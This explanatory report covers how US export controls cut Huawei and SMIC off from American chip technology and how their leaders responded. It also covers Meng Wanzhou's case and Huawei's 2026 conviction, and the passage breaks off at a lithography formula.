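# Huawei and SMIC leadership under US export controls

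## How the United States cut off Huawei's chips in 2019 and 2020, and how its leaders responded

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. Ren Zhengfei, a former military engineer, founded it in 1987, and it became the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment. It also sells smartphones, cloud services and AI processors. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is the largest Chinese company that makes chips for other firms. The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019 and SMIC's in 2020.

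A company that designs advanced chips does so with specialised software and usually sends the finished design to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and until 2020 the foundry TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) made the best of them. Using a foundry spares a designer the enormous cost of a factory, but leaves it with no chips to sell if the foundry stops taking its orders.

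Engineers grade a foundry's technology by process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The names no longer match the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area, and so more speed or less power. Foundries print circuit patterns with light, and the standard method for the most advanced chips is EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the best older machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and export controls bar their sale to China. A Chinese foundry therefore has to print the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The controls on Huawei relied on a different dependence, because American firms supply much of the design software and many of the machines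 that foundries everywhere use to etch, coat and inspect silicon.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with specified US goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add an organisation, it needs much less proof than a criminal court would, only "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

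The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, along with 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories, including HiSilicon. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required suppliers to obtain a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, with a presumption that applications would be denied. The Bureau included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions. It cited a federal indictment in New York as its main example of Huawei's conduct. Prosecutors had charged the company on 13 counts, including supplying goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without a licence, and alleged that it had deceived and obstructed the authorities. The same prosecution had led to the arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng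 Wanzhou, in December 2018.

The Commerce Department eased the effect almost at once. On May 20 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) added a temporary general licence, at first for 90 days, so that phone companies could keep existing Huawei networks running and owners of existing handsets could get support. The licence did not let Huawei obtain parts for new products. Commerce kept extending it until August 2020. When the Bureau asked for comments in spring 2020, companies and trade associations wanted to keep the licence, while private individuals mostly wanted it to end. Some commenters from the first group wrote that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers were using Huawei equipment. The Bureau let the licence lapse, except for the part that allowed security research and the disclosure of vulnerabilities, which it made permanent.

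### The gap at TSMC

A licence requirement applies only to items that are "subject to" the US regulations. American goods are subject to them wherever they are. A foreign-made item is subject to them if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, or if it falls under the foreign direct product rule, which extends licence requirements to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, in 2019 that rule applied only where both the American technology and the finished foreign product were under national security controls, which left out most commercial goods. TSMC could therefore keep making HiSilicon's phone processors in Taiwan on American machines without a US licence.

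Commerce closed this route in two steps. The first took effect on May 15, 2020, and covered two kinds of product (Federal Register, 2020). One was chip designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate created with specified US technology or software, such as circuit layout programs. The other was chips that a foreign plant made to a Huawei design, if any equipment essential to their production, including testing equipment, was itself the product of US technology. A foundry now needed a licence if it knew such a chip was going to Huawei. Chips already in production on May 15 were exempt if they shipped before September 14, 2020.

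That first version still depended on who had designed the chip. Huawei could buy a standard processor that another company had designed and had made on the same production lines. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security about such routes, which also gave those suppliers an advantage over sellers whose comparable products already needed a licence. The Bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which took effect on August 17, extended the control to chips from any plant with the relevant equipment, "no matter from whose design", if the chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a party to the deal in any role.

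One industry association asked the Bureau to exempt older chips, such as those made on 28, 65 and 130 nm nodes, arguing that they were less critical to security. The Bureau refused because it wanted to review every transaction. But it agreed to judge applications case by case where the items could support only equipment below the level of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The same rule extended the restrictions to another 38 Huawei affiliates, many of them part of its cloud business.

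### Washington's reasons and Huawei's objections

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross presented the 2020 rules as fixes to the 2019 listing. In the May rule's announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, he accused Huawei of stepping up efforts to develop domestic technology that still relied on American tools. He made a broader accusation in August, saying in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) that Huawei had worked through third parties to obtain advanced chips that would serve the Chinese Communist Party's policy objectives. In a statement quoted in Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department closes Huawei chip ban escape hatches*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited citizens' privacy, companies' intellectual property and the integrity of future networks.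 He also pointed to further criminal charges, including theft of US technology and racketeering. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei's chip unit says it prepared years ago for doomsday scenario* describes an older worry among American officials that Huawei would act as an agent of the Chinese government and that its equipment endangered the civilian and military communications of the United States and its allies.

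Huawei mostly responded by defending its security and questioning US motives. Ren told Chinese reporters in May 2019 that 5G was "not an atomic bomb" and that his company should not become a target for being ahead. At a June panel discussion, the first transcript in Huawei's *In His Own Words* (2019), he denied that Huawei's equipment had backdoors (hidden means of access) and offered to sign no-backdoor agreements with any country. He also asked how countries under the rule of law could pass judgement without a trial. Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, said on the same panel that President Trump had already offered to reconsider Huawei as part of a trade deal. He argued that the dispute had to be about something other than national security, since no government trades that away.

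Negroponte had a point about how the administration used the measure, but a government can impose a restriction for genuine reasons and later bargain with it. Ren's denial of backdoors, true or not, did not address the Bureau's stated reason for the listing, which concerned Iran and obstruction. His complaint about judgement before trial was relevant, since the Bureau relied on charges that no court had yet decided. Ross's argument was also weak in one respect, because the regulations allowed Huawei's 2019 chip orders from TSMC, and Commerce had to rewrite them before it could stop the orders.

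### The spare tires

HiSilicon dates from 2004, and Ren traces the thinking behind it to a failed sale of Huawei a few years earlier. In *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (2019), Huawei's transcript of a session on May 21, 2019, he says that Huawei had agreed to sell itself to an American company for about $10 billion, but the buyer's board, under a new chair, turned the deal down. Huawei's younger executives opposed looking for another buyer. Ren says he told them that they would then have to "square off against the US" one day and should prepare for it. He told this story in the week it became useful to Huawei, so his account may be tidier than the events were. He described HiSilicon as a support team, comparable to a fuel truck or a field medic, and said it would never become an independent business.

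He Tingbo, HiSilicon's president, wrote to her staff in the early hours of May 17, 2019, as news of the listing spread. Caixin's *Huawei Unit Says It Can Help Ensure Chip Supply Without U.S. Tech* (2019) reports that she told them Huawei had spent years preparing for an "extreme scenario" in which the United States cut off its technology, and that all the contingency plans would go into use "overnight". She called the backup chips spare tires. Sixth Tone's partial translation quotes her as writing that "years of blood and sweat have come good overnight". Her firmest claim, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, was that HiSilicon's work had secured a steady supply of most of Huawei's products, and she said the company would now aim for technological self-sufficiency. Huawei confirmed that the letter was genuine.

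Four days later, Ren went further than she had. Asked about Huawei's strengths, he said that "we can manufacture all the high-end chips we need ourselves", though he mentioned in the same interview that Huawei outsources production to its suppliers. A reporter from *Financial Weekly* pointed out that Huawei did not control the whole chain of production and asked whether Washington might put pressure on companies like TSMC. Ren told the reporter not to worry too much because "this is not happening", but the US rule that applied such pressure came into force 51 weeks later.

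Huawei's "spare tires" were HiSilicon designs that could replace chips from American companies. Ren said that in normal times Huawei used about half of each. The backups were a sound defence against the 2019 listing, which threatened the American half, and Huawei's revenue grew by 19% that year. But they did not protect Huawei from losing the foundry that made HiSilicon's chips. Ren had also assured the reporters that Huawei's most advanced products had the most complete backups, but for phone processors nearly the opposite was true. Fewer foundries could make the more advanced designs, and none could make the most advanced ones without American equipment.

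### The end of Kirin production

The processors in question were HiSilicon's Kirin line, which ran Huawei's best smartphones. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020. On August 7 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, told an industry event in Shenzhen what would follow, and Caixin's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports his speech. Production would end on September 15. The Mate 40, due that autumn, would be the last phone with the company's most advanced chip. Yu called this a "huge loss" and regretted that Huawei had invested in developing chips and not in making them. (Kirin chips returned in 2023, with SMIC as the manufacturer.)

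Huawei was then the world's largest seller of smartphones. It had shipped 55.8 million in the second quarter of 2020, passing Samsung for the first time. More than 70% of those phones went to China, while shipments elsewhere had fallen by 27%. They fell because Google had withdrawn its Android services from new Huawei phones after the 2019 listing and buyers abroad did not want a phone without Google's apps, not yet because of chips. Huawei had no backup ready for Google's software either. When reporters asked Ren about Android in May 2019, he said only that his experts were still working on it.

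Before the deadline Huawei bought all the chips it could. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, reports that the buying helped cut the company's cash flow by 61.5%, to $5.4 billion, and that overseas phone shipments in the last quarter of 2020 were 41% lower than a year before. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expected the stock to run out by the middle of 2021, but some of it lasted far longer. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a teardown of a computer that went on sale in late 2023 and had set off speculation about a Chinese-made 5 nm chip. TSMC had made the processor, which was packaged in the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before the cutoff. The stockpile supplied a few products for years but could not support a phone business that had sold 240 million handsets in 2019.

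In November 2020, Huawei also sold Honor, its budget phone brand. As a separate company, Honor was outside the restrictions and could buy chips again, while Huawei could keep its remaining chips for its own phones.

### Ren's forecast and the accounts

In May 2019 Ren had said that the listing would slow Huawei's growth but would not lead to "negative growth". At the panel on June 17 he was gloomier. He compared Huawei to a Soviet Il-2 aircraft from the Second World War, full of bullet holes, and said the company had thought to protect only the vital parts. He said revenue would be about $30 billion below forecast and stay near $100 billion in 2019 and 2020, and that growth might return in 2021. The South China Morning Post noted that this was the first time he had acknowledged the likely damage. Catherine Chen, a Huawei senior vice president, said on stage that his numbers were not necessarily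 the same each time he spoke. His forecasts can be checked against the figures in Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on year | Cash flow from operations (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | 74.7 | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | 91.4 | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | 35.2 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | 59.7 | 113.7 |

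Ren's June 2019 forecast was too pessimistic about 2019 and 2020. Revenue in 2020 was $136.7 billion, over a third more than he had predicted. In 2021, when he had hoped for growth, it fell to $99.9 billion. In fairness, he was estimating the effect of the listing, a year before the rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC. He was also wary of good results at the time. After revenue rose by 23% in the first half of 2019, he wrote in an August memo that the healthy results did not represent "the real situation" and attributed them to sympathetic Chinese customers who paid on time. Lincoln Daily News' *Huawei founder details 'battle mode' reform plan to beat U.S. crisis* quotes the memo.

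The fall in revenue in 2021 came mainly from phones. CGTN (2022) reports that consumer revenue dropped by 49.6%, while revenue from the carrier business, which sells network equipment, dropped by only 7%. The consumer figure reflects both the sale of Honor and the shortage of chips. *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* (Li, 2022) attributes the jump in net profit to asset sales and better efficiency, so the jump does not show a recovery.

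Three deputy chairmen took turns as Huawei's top executive in these years, under the title of rotating chairman, and supply was a constant theme for them. Ren recalled that in May 2019 Eric Xu, one of the three, telephoned him at two or three in the morning to describe how hard American suppliers were working to get goods ready for Huawei. Ren said the news brought him to tears. In March 2021 Ken Hu blamed the phone business's troubles on a shortage of chips and "unfair sanctions". He said that relief depended on whether the global semiconductor industry could restore cooperation. In remarks that Business Review printed, he also restated Huawei's commitment to a globalised and diversified supply chain. Diversification helps when one supplier fails, but it could do little about a rule that covered every foundry with American equipment.

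Guo Ping was franker about the damage. During 2021, Converge Digest reports, he said that sales to consumers had been "significantly impacted" while sales to businesses were stable. In his message in the annual report, published the following March, he wrote that Huawei's supply network had been put to the test and had managed to stand strong. That was a fair description of the network business but is hard to reconcile with the phone figures, and he conceded that "our fight to survive isn't over yet". He planned to spend more on research, which took 142.7 billion yuan in 2021, or 22.4% of revenue. He also wrote that Huawei would stop relying on having the best individual parts and look for its advantage in whole systems, including a new way of connecting processors so that large clusters could handle AI work.

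## The US prosecution of Huawei, Meng Wanzhou's return and the rotating chairmen

Guo Ping signed that message in the last days of his final turn as rotating chairman. In April 2022 he became head of the supervisory board, which monitors the directors, and Meng Wanzhou, Ren's daughter and Huawei's chief financial officer, replaced him as a rotating chairman. Just over six months earlier, she had been living under curfew in Vancouver while fighting extradition to the United States.

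### Who decides at Huawei

Huawei has never sold shares to the public. Ren owns about 1% of it, and a trade union committee holds the rest for employees. Shareholding employees receive part of the profits but cannot sell their shares to outsiders. They elect a commission of representatives, which elects both boards.

Ren is still chief executive at 82 and can veto major decisions, but the rotating chairmen run the company from day to day. They are deputy chairmen who take six-month turns leading the board and its executive committee. Liang Hua, chairman since March 2018, has a separate role representing the employee shareholders and acting as a check on the rotating chairmen. Ren has defended rotation by arguing that a company's fate should not depend on one person, though his own veto is in tension with that principle. Huawei does not publish its board's votes, so outsiders can only guess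 how much the veto matters.

The first three rotating chairmen, from March 2018, were Guo, Ken Hu and Eric Xu. Xu and David Wang, also known as Wang Tao, held the post in 2026. Wang had previously overseen the business that sells network and computing equipment.

### Skycom and HSBC

The case against Meng centered on what she told a bank about Skycom Tech, a company registered in Hong Kong that did most of its business in Iran. In its indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice described Skycom as Huawei's subsidiary in Iran. Huawei's parent company owned Skycom through a subsidiary until November 2007, when the subsidiary transferred the shares to another entity, which prosecutors said Huawei also controlled.

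Reuters reported in late 2012 and early 2013 that Skycom had offered American computer equipment to Iran's largest mobile operator, and that Meng had once sat on Skycom's board. HSBC, one of Huawei's banks, had just settled a US sanctions case of its own and wanted an explanation. In August 2013 Meng met an HSBC executive in Hong Kong and presented slides. She called Skycom a business partner and said that Huawei had sold its shares in the company and that she had left the board, but she did not say that Huawei still controlled it.

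The omission mattered to HSBC because dollar payments between foreign companies usually pass through American banks. HSBC risked unknowingly breaking US sanctions by handling payments for Skycom's work in Iran. Prosecutors counted about $100 million of such payments between 2010 and 2014 and charged the false account of Skycom as bank fraud.

Prosecutors also looked beyond Meng. Matthew Whitaker, then acting attorney general, said when announcing the charges in January 2019 that the criminal activity "goes all the way to the top", according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had falsely told FBI agents in 2007 that the company complied with US export law and had not dealt directly with any Iranian company, and that a Huawei senior vice president had given Congress a similarly false assurance in 2012. They have not announced any charge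 against Ren.

### Vancouver and the two Canadians

Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport on December 1, 2018, as she changed planes on her way to Mexico. A court granted her bail of C$10 million ten days later, and she spent most of the next three years at home in Vancouver with an electronic tag on her ankle.

Meng's lawyers first argued that Canada could not extradite her for something that was legal there. Extradition requires conduct that would be a crime in both countries, and by 2018 Canada had no sanctions on Iran comparable to the American ones. Heather Holmes, the judge in British Columbia, rejected the argument in May 2020. She held that the essence of the allegation was fraud, which is a crime in Canada too.

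The defence then argued that the authorities had abused the legal process. Border officers had questioned Meng for almost three hours and taken her phones before the police told her that she was under arrest. Ten days after the arrest, Trump had also told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. Negroponte had complained that the president was treating the Entity List, a security measure, as a bargaining chip, and his complaint applied at least as well to Meng's case. Holmes heard the last arguments in August 2021 but never ruled on them, because Meng and the US prosecutors settled first.

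On December 10, 2018, nine days after Meng's arrest, Chinese state security officers detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, who organised trips to North Korea. The authorities accused both of spying and tried them behind closed doors in March 2021. A court sentenced Spavor to 11 years that August. Beijing denied any connection with Meng's case, then released both men within hours of her departure from Vancouver, officially on medical grounds. The White House denied that there had been an exchange and said that prosecutors had acted independently. Beijing's denial is very hard to believe given the timing of the detentions and releases, and Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, call the outcome a prisoner swap.

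### What Meng admitted

Meng entered into a deferred prosecution agreement on September 24, 2021, appearing by video before a federal court in Brooklyn. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charges for a set period and drop them if the defendant keeps to the terms. Meng pleaded not guilty and paid no fine. But in a four-page statement of facts, she accepted that Huawei controlled Skycom, that Skycom's staff were Huawei employees and that what she had told HSBC about the relationship was untrue, and she promised never to contradict the statement.

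Meng had conceded most of the facts that prosecutors needed without admitting guilt, so both sides could describe the result in their own favour. The acting US attorney in Brooklyn said that she had taken responsibility for her principal role in a scheme to defraud a bank, while her lawyer stressed that she had not pleaded guilty. Judge Ann Donnelly dismissed the charges in December 2022, and prosecutors cannot bring them again. The agreement covered only Meng, and the case against Huawei continued.

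The case did not hurt Meng's career. In March 2022 she presented Huawei's annual results and said that the company's ability to make a profit and generate cash was improving. This overstated the improvement, since much of the profit came from asset sales. Her first term as rotating chairman ran from April to September 2023. Huawei launched the phone that brought back its Kirin chips during that term, though work on it must have begun well before. Her second term began in October 2024. A woman who had been a defendant in a US fraud case was thus leading, for six months at a time, the company that prosecutors were about to try. Ren had told shareholders in 2013 that no member of his family would succeed him, and a shared post with a six-month limit does not quite break that promise.

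### The trial in Brooklyn

In February 2020 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced a new 16-count indictment against Huawei, which added charges of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and racketeering conspiracy. Congress wrote the racketeering law to target organised crime. To prove racketeering conspiracy, prosecutors had to show an agreement to conduct an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of crimes, which meant persuading a jury that crime was part of how Huawei operated.

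Huawei went to trial on twelve counts on September 9, 2026. The first witness was Parham Baheshti, an American citizen who had worked for an internet company in Iran and had passed information about Huawei to the US government. He testified that Huawei staff had pitched technology for analysing Iranians and their behaviour online, Neumeister (2026) reports in *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*. Freifeld (2026), in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*, counts more than 60 prosecution witnesses and 15 defence witnesses.

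The trade-secret allegations went back more than two decades. Prosecutors said Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. They described a man working for Huawei who got into a competitor's booth at a Chicago trade show and photographed a device's circuits, and another who took a robotic arm from a T-Mobile laboratory so that colleagues could measure it. Court records also list Motorola Solutions, Quintel USA and Fujitsu as victims.

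Prosecutors needed evidence from higher up to tie such episodes to the people in charge. Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told* reports that they told the jury in their opening that a top executive's deal with the government would seal Huawei's fate. The description fits Meng's 2021 agreement. In her closing argument, prosecutor Meredith Arfa said that "the tone was set at the top" and accused Huawei's leaders and executives of lying to Congress and to banks, violating sanctions and trying to interfere with the investigation.

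Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, answered that the government had strung together the misconduct of a few people in a workforce of about 200,000. He said Huawei had fired the trade-show photographer and had recalled the routers sold in the United States when it discovered the copied code. He argued that much of the supposedly stolen material was already public, and that "you can't steal a secret that isn't a secret". He also said that some of the former employees who testified had grudges, and that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of it to American companies. On Iran, the defence argued that the banks had known about Huawei's business there, according to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026). This would have been a strong defence against a fraud charge if the jury had believed it, since the banks would not have been deceived, but Meng's admissions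 made the argument hard to win.

### The verdict

After four days of deliberation, the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of the 12 counts on November 24. The convictions were for conspiracies to steal trade secrets, commit bank and wire fraud, violate sanctions and launder money, and for several fraud charges (Davis, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). The jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. It also convicted three subsidiaries: Huawei Device in China, and Futurewei and Huawei Device USA in the United States (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026).

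The convictions do not by themselves establish that Huawei's top executives committed crimes. No individual stood trial, and under US federal law a company can be guilty because of what its employees did on its behalf, whether or not its leaders knew. The link to the leadership is still strong on the bank fraud, since Meng had already conceded that what she told HSBC was untrue. It is much weaker on obstruction. Arfa had included obstruction among the accusations against the leaders, but the jury rejected that charge against the company.

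Both sides then overstated the verdict. Tysen Duva, an assistant attorney general, said that Huawei had "built its global empire on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception", which is close to the racketeering theory the jury had just rejected. Huawei said the acquittal confirmed that the racketeering allegations had no factual basis, but an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The company's Chinese statement, reprinted in full by the Tencent News account 超角度 in *华为声明* (2026), also described the five trade-secret disputes as civil matters resolved over the past twenty years. It added that no court had ever found that Huawei infringed intellectual property deliberately or ordered it to pay damages for stealing trade secrets. That claim is carefully worded, because a Seattle jury did find in 2017 that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's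 trade secrets in the dispute over the robot. The jury decided that the conduct was not wilful and malicious, and awarded $4.8 million for breach of contract and nothing for the secrets.

Heberlig said Huawei expects to appeal. Judge Donnelly will sentence the companies on September 14, 2027, and can impose fines, forfeiture and restitution. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that the total could reach billions of dollars. Even that would be manageable for a company with 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion).

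The verdict does not change Huawei's place on the Entity List, which has cost the company far more than any likely penalty. The Commerce Department did not need a conviction to list Huawei, and the restrictions had been in force for seven years by the time of the verdict. The dismissal of Meng's charges did not loosen them either. If an appeal court overturned the convictions, Huawei would have a better argument for removal, but the committee that decides removals would still have to agree unanimously.

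### From survival to thanks

Huawei's leaders changed how they described the effect of US restrictions during 2022. In August, Ren published a memo on the company's internal forum that made survival Huawei's main goal. He expected the world economy to stay weak for three to five years because of war and continued American pressure. Huawei would put profit and cash ahead of size and shrink or close marginal businesses, and he wanted everyone to feel "the chill". Net profit that year fell to 35.6 billion yuan, less than a third of 2021's inflated figure. Four months after the memo, Eric Xu wrote in his New Year message that US restrictions were "our new normal" and that Huawei was back to business as usual.

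In a speech in February 2023, Ren said that Huawei had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones in three years and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. These were his own figures. In 2026 Xu went further and said that the Entity List had made China's chip industry grow.

In October 2026, Ren Zhengfei gave an interview that *The New York Times* published on November 26, two days after the verdict. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes his partly mocking message to the president, "Pass on our thanks to him". Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at their headquarters the Trump Corridor. Ren also predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips, and said that the crackdown had made Huawei "a company of our own country". That phrase also reflects some loss, since Ken Hu was still restating Huawei's commitment to a globalised supply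 chain as recently as 2021.

Xu's claim about the industry is the easier one to support. A company that can no longer buy the best foreign part has to buy a Chinese one, and its orders and engineers help the supplier improve. Later American controls on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also removed much of Huawei's strongest competition in China. Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research, roughly a third more than in 2021. In *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the sanctions made Beijing "double down" on Huawei as a national champion, and he expects the verdict to strengthen its resolve. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, five years before the listing, so the sanctions cannot explain all of the growth.

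It is harder to argue that Huawei itself is better off. Its 2025 revenue was still slightly below its 2020 revenue, although it had sold Honor in between. In the second quarter of 2020 it outsold even Samsung in smartphones, using processors from TSMC's best production line. In September 2026 Xu told reporters that Huawei could not make enough AI chips and servers to meet demand even in China, and so had no plan for a full expansion abroad. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. American controls contribute to the demand for Huawei's products, but they are also largely why it cannot meet that demand. How much Huawei can make depends heavily on SMIC.

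## SMIC's leadership dispute, its state shareholders and its 7-nanometre chips

Unlike Huawei, SMIC has outside shareholders and publishes quarterly accounts, so anyone can trace who owns it. Its most advanced production is much harder to trace because the company discloses little about it. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese-American engineer who had made his career at Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. A state-owned company has been its largest shareholder for most of the time since.

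### The state's stake

That shareholder is China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a telecoms equipment maker. It owns most of its stake through a subsidiary, Datang, which first invested in SMIC at the end of 2008. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists CICT's holding as 13.50% on June 30, 2026. The national chip fund held 6.80%, and a second national fund held 1.49%.

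These stakes add up to about 22%. SMIC argues in its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) that it has no controlling shareholder, because no shareholder owns 30% or nominates half of the directors, and the main shareholders do not act together. That may satisfy stock exchange rules, but CICT and the national funds answer to the same government. Four of the nine directors have ties to them: a former chairman of CICT, one of its vice presidents, the president of the firm that manages the funds, and a vice president of the funds who used to work at the finance ministry. Four others are independent, and the ninth, the chairman, is the only executive.

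The state owns a larger share of some factories than of the parent company. Semiconductor Manufacturing South China, the Shanghai subsidiary that SMIC set up for 14 nm chips and below, agreed in December 2025 to raise its registered capital from $6.5 billion to $10.1 billion. Under that agreement, SMIC owns 41.6%, three national funds own a combined 32.6%, and two Shanghai funds own a combined 19.2%. SMIC keeps control because it appoints most of the subsidiary's directors. The other investors help pay for expensive plants, but SMIC has to share the profits with them. *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (凤凰网财经, 2026) calculates that outside owners of SMIC's subsidiaries were due about 34% of group profit in the third quarter of 2026.

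SMIC, which had traded in Hong Kong since 2004, raised about 53 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in July 2020 by listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. CICT and the second national fund bought shares in the public offering.

### The chairmen and the two chief executives

None of SMIC's last three chairmen built his career in chip engineering. Zhou Zixue, who took over in March 2015, had been chief economist at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. He resigned in September 2021, citing his health. Gao Yonggang, the finance chief and a former Datang accountant, stood in for him until becoming chairman in March 2022. Liu Xunfeng replaced Gao in July 2023, two months after joining the board. Liu had spent his career in chemicals and had run Shanghai Huayi, a chemical company owned by the city.

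SMIC's technical knowledge lies with Zhao Haijun and Liang Mong Song, its co-chief executives since October 2017. Zhao, who has a doctorate from Tsinghua University and once managed SMIC's joint-venture plant in Beijing, runs operations and speaks to investors. Liang runs the development of advanced nodes. He worked at TSMC for 17 years and then went to Samsung, its main rival. TSMC accused him of passing its secrets to Samsung, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court sided with TSMC and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

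Both men were still in their posts in autumn 2026, although neither sits on the board. Zhao presented the third-quarter results in November. Liang, who is in his seventies, rarely appears at such events, according to *梁孟松低調神隱4年？*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. SMIC granted each of them 80,181 restricted share units in April.

### The listing of December 2020

The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List on December 18, 2020. It cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which uses civilian technology to support the armed forces, and evidence that SMIC had dealt with organisations in China's military industry. The Defense Department had put SMIC on a list of companies with military ties two weeks earlier. SMIC replied that it had no relationship with the Chinese military and made chips only for civilian and commercial use.

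The Commerce Department did not publish its evidence, and SMIC does not publish a customer list that outsiders could use to check its denial. Lu Guoqing, the former CICT chairman, joined SMIC's board in 2021 and is also an outside director of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military electronics. His position on both boards links SMIC to the defence industry and raises some doubt about the denial, but it does not show that SMIC makes chips for weapons.

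The restrictions on SMIC were looser than those on Huawei. Suppliers needed a licence for everything subject to US export rules, but the Commerce Department presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and judged other applications case by case. SMIC told investors that the restrictions would do no great harm to its business in the short term but would seriously hamper its work at 10 nm and below.

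The word "uniquely" greatly narrowed the rule, because many of the machines that etch and coat wafers for 7 nm chips can do the same for 28 nm or 14 nm ones. Commerce approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, in about five months, according to data that a House committee released in October 2021. Actual sales would have been lower, because a licence sets a ceiling. Washington restricted equipment for all Chinese plants making advanced chips in October 2022, and the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's best non-EUV machines in 2023. In 2024, when SMIC had been making 7 nm chips for about three years, Commerce extended its restrictions on some of SMIC's affiliates to chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States.

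### Liang's resignation letter

SMIC was already in a leadership crisis when Commerce acted. On December 15, 2020, it appointed Chiang Shang-yi as vice chairman. Chiang had led research at TSMC when Liang worked there. Liang abstained from the board's vote, and within hours his resignation letter was circulating in the Chinese press. He wrote that he had learned of the appointment only on December 9, by phone, and that he felt the company no longer respected or trusted him.

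Liang also defended his record in the letter. He wrote that in three years he and a team of 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC through five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, which would normally take a company ten years or more. Development of the 7 nm process was complete, he wrote, and trial production would start in April 2021. Work had begun on the most critical parts of 5 nm and 3 nm, but full development would have to wait for EUV machines.

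SMIC's shares fell by about 5% the next day. The company confirmed that it knew of Liang's conditional wish to resign, and by the end of the month it was listing him as co-chief executive again. It later disclosed in its annual report that it had given him a home worth 22.5 million yuan. SMIC evidently thought he would be hard to replace, especially in the month when it lost free access to American equipment.

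The dispute was partly personal, but it probably also involved a disagreement about strategy. Chiang favoured advanced packaging, which joins several simpler chips so that they work like one better chip. That would have suited a company with no prospect of buying EUV machines. Liang wanted to keep shrinking the transistors. Chiang left in November 2021, after less than a year, saying he wanted more time with his family. Liang gave up his board seat the same day but kept his job. Young Kwang Leei, an independent director who had also worked at TSMC, left too. Zhao left the board in 2022. SMIC's chief executives thus lost their board votes but still ran the factories, and the state shareholders' nominees gained relative influence on the board.

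### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

A formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

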